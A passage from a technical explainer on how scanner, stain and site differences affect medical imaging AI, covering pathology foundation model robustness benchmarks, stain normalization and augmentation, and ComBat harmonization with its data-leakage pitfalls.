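Howard and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of threefold cross-validation, which splits the data into three parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other two. The standard version spread each site's slides over all three parts, while the "preserved-site" version kept each site's slides in one part. Keeping sites together can leave one part with too few patients who have the trait of interest, so the researchers used quadratic programming, a type of mathematical optimization, to balance the trait across the parts as evenly as possible. In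 32 of 58 cases, the balance was as good as in the standard version.

Across these 58 traits, including mutations, tumor stage and survival, the AUC was on average 0.069 lower with preserved-site cross-validation. The change ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 traits that the networks could predict with standard cross-validation, 20 were no longer significantly predictable. Some of the loss may have occurred because the networks had difficulty with unfamiliar stains, not because they had relied on shortcuts. In either case, the lower AUC is closer to what a new hospital should expect.

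### The same 384 slides on five scanners

Most current pathology models are built on a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images. The foundation model turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Developers usually freeze the foundation model's weights and train a small model on the embeddings for each diagnostic task.

Thiringer and colleagues tested whether these embeddings stay the same when only the scanner changes. They scanned H&E slides of breast tumors from 384 patients at one Stockholm hospital, each on five devices: a Grundium Ocus20, a Grundium Ocus40, a Philips scanner and two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model. They then extracted features from the images with 13 pathology models and a ResNet trained on everyday photographs. All tiles had the same number of micrometers per pixel.

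The study matched each slide scanned on one device to the slide with the most similar embedding on another device. Between the Ocus20 and the Philips scanner, the match was the same slide in 81.8% of cases for CONCHv1.5, which was trained on images and text, but only 25.8% for Phikon-v2, which was trained on images alone. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, it was the same slide in nearly every case for all models. Most of the difference between scanners therefore comes from their design and settings rather than from the individual machine.

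A model can place two scans of the same slide close together without being robust. The ResNet had the smallest distances between such scans, but it also placed different patients' slides close together, so it often failed to find the right match.

The team trained small models on TCGA breast slides to predict tumor grade (in two versions) and the status of the estrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor and HER2, three proteins that guide treatment. They then applied the models to all five sets of scans. The AUC was largely stable across scanners, although grade predictions were somewhat worse on the Ocus20 for most models.

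The yes-or-no predictions were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means that a patient gets the same result on every scanner, and 0 means that results from different scanners match no more often than they would by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER.

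The effect of a given kappa on patients depends on how often the model flags them. If it flags a share p of patients on every scanner, a patient flagged on one scanner has a p + kappa × (1 − p) chance of being flagged on another. HER2 was positive in 8.8% of these tumors. If a HER2 model flags that share and has a kappa of 0.4, only 45% of the patients it flags on one scanner would also be flagged on a second. If an ER model flags 80% of patients (an illustrative figure) and has a kappa of 0.85, 97% of them would be flagged again.

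Predicted probabilities also shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners, even though the models ranked patients in largely the same order. Each scanner may therefore need its own threshold, as with the mammography systems.

Larger and newer models were not consistently more robust. CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were the most stable overall, perhaps because their training images came from varied published figures, but they were not the best at the diagnostic tasks. H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate the larger H-Optimus-0, gave more consistent yes-or-no predictions than the original, but its probabilities still shifted between scanners.

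All the slides came from one hospital and one type of cancer. The study also deliberately left out stain normalization, so its results show how sensitive the models themselves are, not how well a corrected pipeline could perform.

### PathoROB and its robustness index

PathoROB is a public benchmark that measures how much foundation models respond to the hospital a slide comes from. It covers 34 medical centers and 28 biological classes, such as tumor and normal tissue. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, June 2026) used it to test 20 models.

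Its robustness index examines each tile's nearest neighbors, the tiles with the most similar embeddings. It counts two kinds of neighbors:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbors of the same class from other hospitals, and OS is the number of neighbors of another class from the same hospital. The index ignores neighbors that share both class and hospital, or neither, because they do not show whether class or hospital made the tiles similar. Suppose a tumor tile has 50 neighbors, of which 18 are tumor tiles from other hospitals and 12 are normal tiles from its own. The index is 18/(18 + 12), or 0.60. An index of 1 means that all the counted neighbors share the tile's class, and 0 means that they all share its hospital instead.

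An earlier index with the same name uses a different scale. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) divided the number of neighbors of the same class by the number from the same center. The model UNI2-h scored 0.93, which would be excellent on PathoROB's scale but here meant that slightly more neighbors shared the hospital than the cancer type.

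None of the 20 foundation models tested in the PathoROB benchmark was fully robust. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop the benchmark, a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a model classified a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had learned to associate that tile's hospital with healthy tissue. Correcting the embeddings without retraining the foundation model substantially reduced the risk of such errors but did not eliminate it.

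Models seem to rank fairly consistently across multi-hospital datasets. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used a different measure and found that 20 models ranked similarly on three benchmarks. But a model that does well across hospitals may still do badly across scanners. Virchow2 has one of the higher PathoROB scores (0.86), yet Thiringer and colleagues found its embeddings among the least consistent between scanners. PathoROB compares hospitals that differ in surgery, staining and equipment at once, so its index can't replace a test of the same slides on different scanners.

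### Fine-tuning foundation models

Developers can also fine-tune the foundation model itself instead of correcting its embeddings afterwards. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raising the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. However, their preprint did not describe the training data or the method as of September 2026, according to the PLISM-based fine-tuning paper, whose own method, SPECTRA, is public.

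SPECTRA takes tiles from many places in the PLISM tissue, each under two combinations of scanner and stain. For each tile i, it minimizes a loss that in simplified form is

loss = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/0.07) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/0.07)]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the embeddings of place i under the first combination and place j under the second. The loss falls when the model matches a tile to the tile from the same place rather than to one of 899 others. All candidates have the same scanner and stain, so recognizing the scanner does not help the model find the match. The number of weights trained is less than 5% of the number in the original network.

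The table compares PathoROB scores for five models that both teams fine-tuned.

| Model | Original | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's scores may be slightly optimistic, because its developers used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep. They also tested whether the models could find the matching tile among 256 candidates on scanners and stains left out of training. The success rate rose from 75–98% to more than 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. Matching across stains is harder partly because the differently stained sections are adjacent slices of tissue, which contain different cells. The tiles came from the same places in the tissue as in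 training, so this does not test the models on new tissue.

The effect on other tasks is modest. On Patho-Bench, one of three benchmarks, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The 43% improvement in performance that Filiot and colleagues report is the average reduction in the models' summed ranks on the three benchmarks. The researchers work at Waiv, the company that released the fine-tuned models.

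Their results also suggest that the scanner matters. In lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals, Phikon-v2 before fine-tuning grouped together the three hospitals that used the same scanner model and separated the two that used other models. After fine-tuning, it grouped the tiles by whether they contained cancer. Because only two hospitals used other scanners, staining differences could also explain the original grouping.

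SPECTRA made calibration worse for several models. Thiringer and colleagues found the most persistent problem when comparing predicted probabilities for the same slide on different scanners, but neither team's benchmarks make this comparison. A hospital that adopts a fine-tuned model should therefore still check the model's thresholds.

### Frozen models on blood cells

Frozen models can fail much more severely when specimen preparation changes along with the scanner. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 frozen models on images of single white blood cells. They trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings from one dataset, then applied it to three other datasets from different microscopes and laboratories.

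Macro-F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct for each cell type, then averages over the types. Every model had a macro-F1 of at least 0.98 on the original dataset, but scores fell by 34% to 72% on the others. DinoBloom-L, the best model on the original dataset, scored 0.552 on one of the new datasets and ranked tenth of 15. The average gap between the classifiers' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.4 to 35 percentage points.

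DinoBloom tolerated simulated stain changes well but still failed on the real images, so a laboratory that tests only digital recoloring could wrongly conclude that a model is safe. The four datasets also came from different patients, so the scanner and stain may not explain the whole drop in performance.

The largest measurable change was in the average value of each number in the embedding. Shifting and rescaling the new embeddings to match the training data's average and spread helped when the cell types were balanced, but it lowered macro-F1 by about 0.07 with a realistic mixture of cells. Neutrophils are the most common white cells in normal blood, so they have the most influence on the average, and the correction removes differences due to their abundance as if the scanner had caused them.

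Sharma and Tapadiva instead calculated an average for each predicted cell type and gave all types equal weight. This raised macro-F1 by 0.059 on average but reduced the confidence gap only from 35 to 29 points. Adjusting the confidence alone, using labeled cells from the new dataset, reduced the gap to 7 points.

### Stain normalization step by step

Stain normalization corrects the image before the network processes it, whereas the methods so far correct embeddings or the network itself. The widely used method that Macenko and colleagues published in 2009 estimates how much of each dye a pixel contains, then redraws the pixel with the dye colors of a reference slide. The illustrative example below uses a purple pixel with red, green and blue values of (115, 57, 169), where white is 255 in each channel.

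1. The software converts each color value I to optical density with the formula OD = −log₁₀(I/255). If one layer of dye lets through half the light, two layers let through a quarter. The optical density goes from 0.3 to 0.6, so it is proportional to the amount of dye. The example pixel has optical densities of (0.35, 0.65, 0.18). The software ignores nearly white pixels, which contain little tissue.
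2. It finds the stain vectors, the optical densities that one unit of each dye produces in red, green and blue. Every pixel should be a mixture of the two dyes, so the optical densities of all pixels lie close to a plane. The software finds this plane with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. It takes directions near the two edges of the cloud of pixels as pure hematoxylin and pure eosin. Suppose these are (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11).
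3. It calculates the concentration of each dye by solving OD = hematoxylin × first vector + eosin × second vector. The pixel contains 0.5 units of hematoxylin and 0.3 of eosin.
4. It rescales the concentrations so that the most strongly stained pixels match those of the reference. If the slide has 25% more hematoxylin than the reference and the same amount of eosin, the pixel's values become 0.4 and 0.3.
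5. It replaces the stain vectors with those of the reference, say (0.56, 0.72, 0.41) and (0.22, 0.80, 0.56), and converts the result back to color. The pixel becomes (131, 76, 119), which is paler and less blue.

The estimate in step 2 fails if the image contains little of one dye or has pen marks. Estimating the vectors from the whole slide is therefore safer than estimating them from each tile. Step 4 can also hide real differences, since a tumor with unusually dark nuclei may look more ordinary afterward.

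*SemaNorm* (2026) explains that Reinhard's method matches the mean and standard deviation of each channel in LAB, a color space that separates brightness from color. The method does not estimate dyes. It is simple, but it makes a tile full of nuclei too pink if the reference contains mostly connective tissue. Vahadane's method separates the dyes in optical density, like Macenko's, but it requires all amounts to be non-negative and favors solutions in which each pixel contains mainly one dye. This fits real tissue better but takes more computing. Generative networks can also translate one stain's appearance into another's.

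### Why an absorption model can't undo every scanner effect

Macenko's and Vahadane's methods assume that pixel values show how much light passed through the tissue. But scanners process color before saving the image, and whether normalization can undo this depends on the type of processing.

Some scanner processing does not interfere with the correction. For example, if a scanner brightens the image by storing each transmitted fraction T as T^0.45, every optical density shrinks to 45% of its true value, but the directions of the stain vectors stay the same. Step 4 then corrects the reduced stain strength.

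Mixing between color channels is harder to undo. Suppose one unit of a dye lets through 10% of green light and 79% of red light, and the scanner's green channel records 90% of the green signal plus 10% of the red. The channel then reads 0.169, an apparent optical density of 0.77. Two units let through 1% of green and 63% of red, so the channel reads 0.072, an apparent optical density of 1.14. Doubling the dye raises the apparent density by only 48%. Light and dark areas therefore seem to have different stain vectors, so a single pair of vectors cannot correct both.

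Stain normalization also changes each pixel separately, so it cannot restore focus, add resolution or remove compression artifacts. This may be partly why texture in the TCGA slides still revealed their site after normalization.

### Normalization compared with augmentation

Stain augmentation also separates the dyes, but it adds color variation instead of removing it. During training, the software multiplies the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin in each tile by random factors, for instance between 0.8 and 1.2, and converts the result back to color. Training on the same tissue in many shades makes the network rely less on the exact color. Color augmentation randomly changes hue, saturation and brightness without separating the dyes. Developers can also add random blur, sharpening and compression to imitate differences between scanners.

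In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019), Tellez and colleagues compared the two approaches on slides of four organs from nine laboratories. Color augmentation was essential for good results on slides from unfamiliar laboratories, and normalization alone was not enough. But they trained smaller networks from scratch, whereas most developers now start from a pretrained foundation model.

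The evidence on normalization for foundation models is mixed. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) reports an average balanced accuracy of 94.0% on stain-normalized tiles of colorectal tissue and 86.9% on a version without normalization, so these models still depend on color to some degree. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tested UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow on tiles from outside their training hospitals, and normalization helped in only some of the comparisons. It raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points or more in some and lowered it by similar amounts in others, so a hospital cannot assume that normalization is harmless.

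More varied training data looks more promising. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumors in controlled staining and scanning experiments. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust to the changes, particularly when the training set for the diagnostic task included a few slides with different stains. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to a foundation model with strong augmentation, after which the model's features contained less dataset-specific information. Neither study compared augmentation with Macenko's method on the same foundation models, so Tellez's ranking may not hold for them. MIDOG and Camelyon17 are public benchmarks for such tests on unfamiliar scanners and hospitals.

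### When to use either or both

The choice depends mainly on which parts of the model a team can still train.

| Situation | Augmentation | Normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning a network | Use by default | Add if it helps on labeled slides from outside laboratories |
| Frozen foundation model with a new diagnostic model | Train on slides with several stains and scanners, or on embeddings of recolored tiles | Add only after the same test |
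| Finished commercial product | Not possible | Use only if the developer specifies it |

Combining stain normalization with color augmentation makes sense when a new laboratory's stain lies far outside the range seen in training. Normalization brings the colors closer to those in the training data, and augmentation prepares the network for the differences that remain. As with any preprocessing, the team has to apply the same normalization in training and in routine use.

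*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) tests how much stain variation a model tolerates by simulating stain changes toward measured targets. The blood-cell results show why teams should also test the model on real slides from other laboratories.

When only the scanner changes, the laboratory should scan a set of stored slides on both devices and compare the model's scores. If the difference between a slide's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.10, the laboratory can estimate the average shift to within about 0.02 using 100 slides. That is enough to detect a large shift without new diagnoses, but not to set a new threshold.

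## ComBat: correcting measurements statistically

Hospitals cannot call back thousands of patients for another MRI the way a laboratory can rescan stored slides on a second device, so researchers who combine existing scans from several machines often correct the measurements instead. The most common method is ComBat, short for "combine batches". It adjusts numbers computed from images, such as the thickness of a brain region, a radiomic feature or an embedding, and usually leaves the images unchanged.

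### From gene chips to brain scans

*‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data* (Johnson, Rabinovic and Li, 2007) introduced ComBat for microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Laboratories process these chips in batches, and differences in chemicals, staff and room conditions shift the measurements from batch to batch. Earlier corrections needed more than 25 samples per batch, which most studies did not have. ComBat works with smaller batches because it pools information across all the genes to make the estimate of the batch effect on each gene more stable.

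Brain imaging has a similar problem, with many measurements per person but often few people per scanner. Fortin, Cullen and colleagues treated each scanner as a batch in *Harmonization of cortical thickness measurements across scanners and sites* (2017). They had already used ComBat on diffusion MRI, which tracks how water moves through tissue.

### The model and the correction

For measurement v in person j on scanner i, ComBat assumes

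yᵢⱼᵥ = αᵥ + Xᵢⱼβᵥ + γᵢᵥ + δᵢᵥεᵢⱼᵥ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The measured value |
| α | The overall mean of the measurement |
| X | The person's covariates, such as age and sex |
| β | The effect of each covariate on the measurement |
| γ | The additive scanner effect, which shifts all values |
| δ | The multiplicative scanner effect, which widens or narrows their spread |
| ε | The remaining variation between people, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ |

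The software first estimates α, β and σ by ordinary regression and puts all measurements on a common scale:

z = (y − α − Xβ) / σ

It then estimates γ and δ for each scanner from the mean and spread of that scanner's z values, and adjusts both estimates by a procedure called shrinkage. An asterisk marks the adjusted estimates. The corrected value is

y* = σ(z − γ*) / δ* + α + Xβ

In an illustrative example without covariates or shrinkage, cortical thickness has a mean of 2.50 mm and a standard deviation of 0.20 mm on scanner A, and a mean of 2.80 mm and a standard deviation of 0.30 mm on scanner B. Both scanned equal numbers of people, so the overall mean is 2.65 and σ is √((0.20² + 0.30²)/2), or 0.255. For scanner B, γ is (2.80 − 2.65)/0.255 = 0.588 and δ is 0.30/0.255 = 1.177. A person on scanner B with a thickness of 3.10 mm has a z of 1.765, and the corrected value is

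0.255 × (1.765 − 0.588) / 1.177 + 2.65 = 2.905 mm

This person was one standard deviation above the mean for scanner B and is now one standard deviation above the common mean. Someone who measured 2.70 mm on scanner A, also one standard deviation above the mean there, ends up at 2.905 mm too.

Suppose the people on scanner B are younger and their cortex really is 0.10 mm thicker on average. The scanners cause only 0.20 mm of the 0.30 mm gap. ComBat without covariates still gives both groups a mean of 2.65 mm, so it removes the real difference along with the scanner effect. If researchers include age as a covariate, and the ages on the two scanners overlap, ComBat can estimate the effect of age from people scanned on the same machine. If that estimate is accurate, the corrected means are 2.60 and 2.70 mm.

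ComBat preserves only the differences between groups that recorded covariates explain, and treats the rest as scanner effects. Scanning the same traveling subjects at several sites separates measurement bias from sampling bias directly.

### How shrinkage works

With ten people on a scanner, a few unusual brains can make the scanner effect in one region look much larger than it is. ComBat therefore pulls each estimate toward the scanner's average effect over all measurements. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because the data themselves supply the prior expectation. For the additive effect, the formula is

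γ* = wγ̂ + (1 − w)γ̄, where w = nτ² / (nτ² + δ*²)

Here γ̂ is the shift estimated from this measurement alone, γ̄ is the scanner's average shift over all measurements, τ² is the variance of those shifts, and n is the number of people imaged on the scanner.

Suppose a scanner shifts measurements by 0.5 standard deviations on average, with τ² = 0.04 and δ* = 1, and one region shows a shift of 1.1. With ten people, w is 0.29 and the adjusted shift is 0.67. With 200 people, w is 0.89 and the adjusted shift is 1.03, close to the region's own estimate.

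The multiplicative effect has a similar formula:

δ*² = [θ + ½Σ(z − γ*)²] / (λ + n/2 − 1)

The sum runs over the people imaged on the scanner, and θ and λ describe how the scanner's variances are distributed across measurements. Each formula uses the other's result, so the software alternates between them until the values converge.

Shrinkage assumes that a scanner affects all measurements in a similar way. Fortin and colleagues warn that this may not hold for individual voxels across the whole brain, because scanner effects differ between tissues. They suggest correcting each tissue type separately.

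### What the correction achieves

Fortin and colleagues analyzed the thickness of 98 cortical regions in two studies of depression, one with 187 people on four scanners and the other with 236 people on seven. The four sites in the first study had coordinated their protocols, but thickness differed significantly between sites in 60 of the 98 regions. In the second study, 87 regions differed, and the 3 tesla scanners gave higher values than the 1.5 tesla ones.

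Before correction, a classifier identified the site from the thickness values with 76.6% accuracy in the first study. After ComBat, its accuracy was 36.3%, about the same as guessing (36.9%). In the second study, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 41.0%. A plain regression that shifts only each scanner's mean, while allowing for covariates, achieved much of this improvement, lowering accuracy to 38.7% in the first study and 44.4% in the second, but only ComBat also removed the differences in spread between scanners.

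The results for age show how much the covariates matter. The first study included people aged 18 to 65, and the second included people aged 58 to 95. In the combined data, the correlation between age and median thickness was −0.70 before correction and −0.79 after ComBat with age as a covariate. When the researchers subtracted scanner means without accounting for age, the correlation weakened to −0.26, because they removed most of the age-related difference in thickness between the studies along with the scanner effect.

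Correction can also remove false findings. Before correction, 30 regions seemed to differ between men and women, and afterwards none did. To check this, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of the uncorrected data with equal numbers of men and women from each scanner. Of these subsets, 981 showed no difference in any region, so the 30 findings probably came from the uneven mix of men and women across scanners.

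*Investigation of ComBat Harmonization on Radiomic and Deep Features* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested ComBat on 172 radiomic features of the liver and spleen, computed from 3,857 abdominal MRI examinations at three hospitals. On Siemens scanners, 132 of these features differed significantly between 1.5 and 3 tesla before correction, and none did afterwards. Of 1,024 features from a neural network, 911 differed before correction, and again none did afterwards.

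### Why removing the difference is not enough

ComBat gives every scanner nearly the same mean and spread, so a test for different means on the same data will usually find nothing. Replacing every patient's value with the overall mean would also pass this test, but the result would be useless for diagnosis. Jia and colleagues did not test whether the corrected features predict anything. Each manufacturer's scanners were also at a different hospital, and the only covariates were age and sex, so correcting for manufacturer may have removed real differences in liver disease between the hospitals' patients.

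Applied to a single measurement without covariates, ComBat cannot change the AUC within one scanner, because it preserves the order of that scanner's values. It can help a model that is trained on data from several scanners or applies one threshold to all of them, but only testing the model can show whether it does.

Fortin and colleagues tested whether ComBat improved predictions of age. It significantly improved linear regression but made no significant difference to support vector regression with a radial kernel, a more flexible method. They appear to have corrected all the data, with age as a covariate, before splitting the people into training and test groups. If so, the ages that the model had to predict had already influenced the corrected measurements.

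Significance tests can mislead in the other direction when a dataset is very large. Horng, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate testing and effect size measures for batch effect evaluation*, corrected radiomic features of mammograms from three centers and several years. The share of features that differed significantly between these groups fell only from 99.6% to 95.7%, although the differences shrank to nearly zero. Researchers should report how large the remaining differences are, not just how many are significant.

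### Where ComBat fails

ComBat fails most seriously when the scanner is linked to the disease. If one scanner imaged only patients and another only healthy people, no calculation can separate the effect of the disease from that of the scanner. Leek, Scharpf and colleagues had warned biologists that such links lead to wrong conclusions in *Tackling the widespread and critical impact of batch effects in high-throughput data*.

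*Category-ComBat with distribution coefficient* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this situation. The study combined 789 lung nodules on CT from three public collections and treated each collection as a center. All 223 benign nodules came from one collection, so the other two contained only malignant ones. The average AUC for recognizing malignant nodules was 0.84 with uncorrected features and 0.82 with ComBat. Confounding by site may have inflated even the uncorrected AUC.

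Zhang and colleagues modified ComBat to use separate means for benign and malignant nodules, and the AUC rose to 0.89. They estimated the parameters from the training nodules alone, but correcting any nodule this way also requires its diagnosis, which the model is supposed to predict. If they used the test nodules' diagnoses in the correction, the AUC of 0.89 is too high.

Scans can also differ in several ways at once. Huchthausen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of radiomic feature harmonization techniques for benign and malignant pulmonary nodules*, studied 567 chest CT scans that differed in tube voltage, X-ray focal spot size, manufacturer and use of contrast agent. They used nested ComBat, which corrects for one cause at a time and searches for the best order. They counted a feature as independent of the settings only if it no longer differed significantly between any of them,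 in either benign or malignant nodules.

| Correction | Independent features |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09% |
| All nodules together | 2.1% |
| All together, with the nodule group as a covariate | 27.3% |
| Each nodule group separately | 90.9% |

Contrast agent was the most frequent remaining cause. It can accumulate more in tumors than in healthy tissue, so a single correction may not suit both benign and malignant nodules. Adding a covariate allows the groups to have different means, but the correction still relies on a setting affecting both in the same way.

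The 90.9% figure does not make separate correction the best choice for diagnosis, because the test looked for differences within the benign and malignant groups, and separate correction removes those differences. Separate correction also requires knowing which group a new nodule belongs to. The fairest comparison uses the screening scans, whose diagnosis was unknown at the time and which formed their own group. On these scans, separate correction and correction with the covariate both led to a higher AUC than correcting all nodules together, but neither was conclusively better than the other.

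Dividing the data by four settings and three nodule groups leaves some combinations with very little data. Huchthausen and colleagues had to exclude scans with rare settings, along with one of their 50 training and test splits. In Jia's study, only 12 examinations came from the Philips 3 tesla scanner. For one spleen feature, the corrected values from this scanner still had a visibly different distribution, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few scans, a significance test can miss a substantial error.

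ComBat also has no γ or δ for a scanner that was not in the training data. Huchthausen and colleagues excluded test scans with settings absent from the training set, which a hospital cannot do with its patients. A hospital with a new scanner must first collect enough scans to estimate the correction. With 30 patients, the standard error of the average shift is about 0.18 standard deviations (1/√30). If these patients are sicker than those on the other scanners, ComBat will also treat part of the effect of their disease as a scanner effect.

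### Leaked diagnoses

Data leakage occurs when a model's test uses information that would not be available for a new patient. Many studies correct the whole dataset with ComBat before dividing it into training and test data, so the test patients influence the correction. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the correction from the training data alone. But *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024) notes that information about diagnoses can still leak.

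If diagnosis is linked to the scanner, ComBat removes signs of disease unless diagnosis is included as a covariate. But including it means that correcting a test patient's data requires that patient's diagnosis, which leaks the answer to the model that is supposed to predict it. Nieto and colleagues argue that this leak explains the improvements reported for ComBat in such datasets, and they maintain the claim in the 2026 journal version of their paper.

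The formula shows how a diagnosis gets into the measurements. Let X be 1 for patients and 0 for healthy people, and let β be the effect of the disease. The term Xβ appears twice, once divided by δ* and once not, so labeling someone as a patient changes the corrected value by

β(1 − 1/δ*)

On scanner B in the example above, δ is 1.177. If the disease thins the cortex by 0.20 mm, labeling someone as a patient lowers the corrected thickness by 0.03 mm, whatever the scan shows. This hardly matters in one region, but similar changes across many regions form a pattern that a model can learn.

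Nieto's team tested this on four tasks. For each, they built one dataset in which the target was strongly linked to the site and one in which it was not. To link age to site, they took people in their early twenties from one brain MRI collection, people over 60 from another, and the ages in between from two more. For sex, one collection was 95% female and the other 5%. For dementia or mild cognitive impairment, one site had 100 patients and 10 healthy people, and the other had the reverse. The last task used blood tests from 20 intensive care units to predict whether patients with sepsis would die.

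The table gives the average error for age (lower is better) and the AUC for the other tasks. For the "Target leaked" column, the researchers estimated the correction from training data but used the test labels to apply it.

| Task | Target linked to site | No correction | ComBat without target | Target leaked | PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | Yes | 6.2 | 15.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
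| Age (years) | No | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Sex | Yes | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sex | No | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Dementia or impairment | Yes | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Dementia or impairment | No | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Death from sepsis | Yes | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Death from sepsis | No | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the target was linked to the site, ComBat without the target greatly harmed predictions. In the age task, the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. When there was no link, no version of ComBat did much better than pooling the uncorrected data. The researchers acknowledge that harmonization may help in other tasks, and that most real datasets lie between these two extremes.

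PrettYharmonize, the team's remedy, avoids using the test patient's true label:

1. It estimates the ComBat correction from the training data, with the target as a covariate, and trains a prediction model on the corrected data.
2. It corrects each new patient's measurements once for every possible label, for instance once as if the patient had dementia and once as if not.
3. The prediction model makes a prediction from each version.
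4. A second model combines these predictions into a final answer.

The method relies on the small differences between the versions, which for ComBat are the β(1 − 1/δ*) terms. It produces only a prediction, not a corrected dataset that researchers could reuse. Like ordinary ComBat, it also needs a known site.

On four simulated datasets with no real signal, where only the site was linked to the target, a model without correction had a balanced accuracy of 75% to 83%. PrettYharmonize lowered this to between 52% and 59%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing. On four datasets with a real signal, it changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

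The results on real data are harder to interpret. PrettYharmonize matched or exceeded the leaking version without using any test labels, so such gains are possible without leaked labels. However, it did better than no correction only in tasks where the test data contained the same link between site and target as the training data. In the sepsis task, its AUC was 0.86 compared with 0.77 for uncorrected data when there was a link, but 0.71 compared with 0.72 when there was none. Some of the gain may therefore come from recognizing the site. A test at hospitals with a different link, or none, would show how much.

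### Variants for particular failures

Ordinary ComBat treats two scans of one patient as if they came from different people. Longitudinal ComBat adds a term for each person, so the software can compare a patient's later scans with the earlier ones. This suits studies of aging or disease progression, in which some participants change scanners. But researchers are still meant to apply longitudinal ComBat after collecting all the data, as Fitzgerald and Talavage (2025) note in *Evaluating Transferability of ComBat Harmonization of Diffusion Tensor Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data*.

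Another variant also corrects the covariance, which describes how measurements vary together. Ordinary ComBat corrects each measurement separately, so it can miss differences in covariance between scanners. Suppose two regions have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 on both scanners, but their correlation is 0.8 on one scanner and 0.2 on the other. The difference between the regions then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.2), or 0.63, on the first scanner and √(2 × 0.8), or 1.26, on the second. A model that uses this difference would still show a large scanner effect. The covariance variant also aligns the correlations, but estimating them requires data from more people than estimating means does.

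Whenever researchers add patients and rerun ordinary ComBat, all the previously corrected values change. Transferable ComBat avoids this by saving the parameters and applying them to new patients on the same scanners, which a model in routine use also requires. It does not solve the problem of correcting data from a new scanner.

Fitzgerald and Talavage tested saved ComBat parameters on diffusion MRI of 314 adolescents from two sites, one using a GE scanner and the other a Siemens. Applying the saved parameters to new scans made the two sites' data more alike, but less so than running ComBat on everyone. They could add roughly 10% to 25% more people for one diffusion measure, and up to 10% more for another, before site differences became noticeable in the combined data.

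The comparison favors ordinary ComBat because the researchers test it on the same people whose measurements it adjusts. After ordinary ComBat, the two sites differed slightly less than two random groups from the same site did. The researchers take this as a sign that it may also remove some real variation.

Saved parameters can also become outdated. At one center in Horng's mammography study, images differed more from the 2008 images with each later study year.

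### Using ComBat inside cross-validation

A team that wants an honest estimate of a model's accuracy has to repeat the correction for every split into a training part and a test part:

1. Before any correction, count the patients with and without the disease on each scanner, and compare their ages and sexes. If the scanner almost determines the diagnosis, ComBat cannot separate the two, and the team needs traveling subjects or more balanced data.
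2. Split the data by patient, so that all scans of one person are in the same part. Each scanner in the test part also needs enough scans in the training part.
3. Estimate α, β, σ, γ* and δ* from the training part alone. Use only covariates that will be known for a new patient, such as age and sex, and leave out whatever the model has to predict.
4. Correct the training part and train the model on it. Any selection of features also belongs in this step.
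5. Correct the test part with the saved parameters, without estimating them again, and test the model.
6. Train and test a second model on the uncorrected data with the same splits. Compare the two models on each scanner separately as well as on all scanners together, because a pooled AUC can reward a model for recognizing the scanner.
7. Shuffle the diagnoses among the patients of each scanner and repeat the whole procedure. The AUC within each scanner should fall to about 0.5. If it stays clearly higher over many shuffles, information about the diagnoses is leaking.

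These steps estimate accuracy for new patients on known scanners. To estimate accuracy at a new hospital, the team should leave out one hospital completely and divide its patients into two groups. The team can then estimate γ* and δ* for the new scanner from one group, without using any diagnoses, and test the model on the other. Repeating this with 20, 50 and 100 patients in the first group shows how many scans a hospital would have to collect before the correction improves accuracy.

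## Translating images from one scanner's appearance to another's

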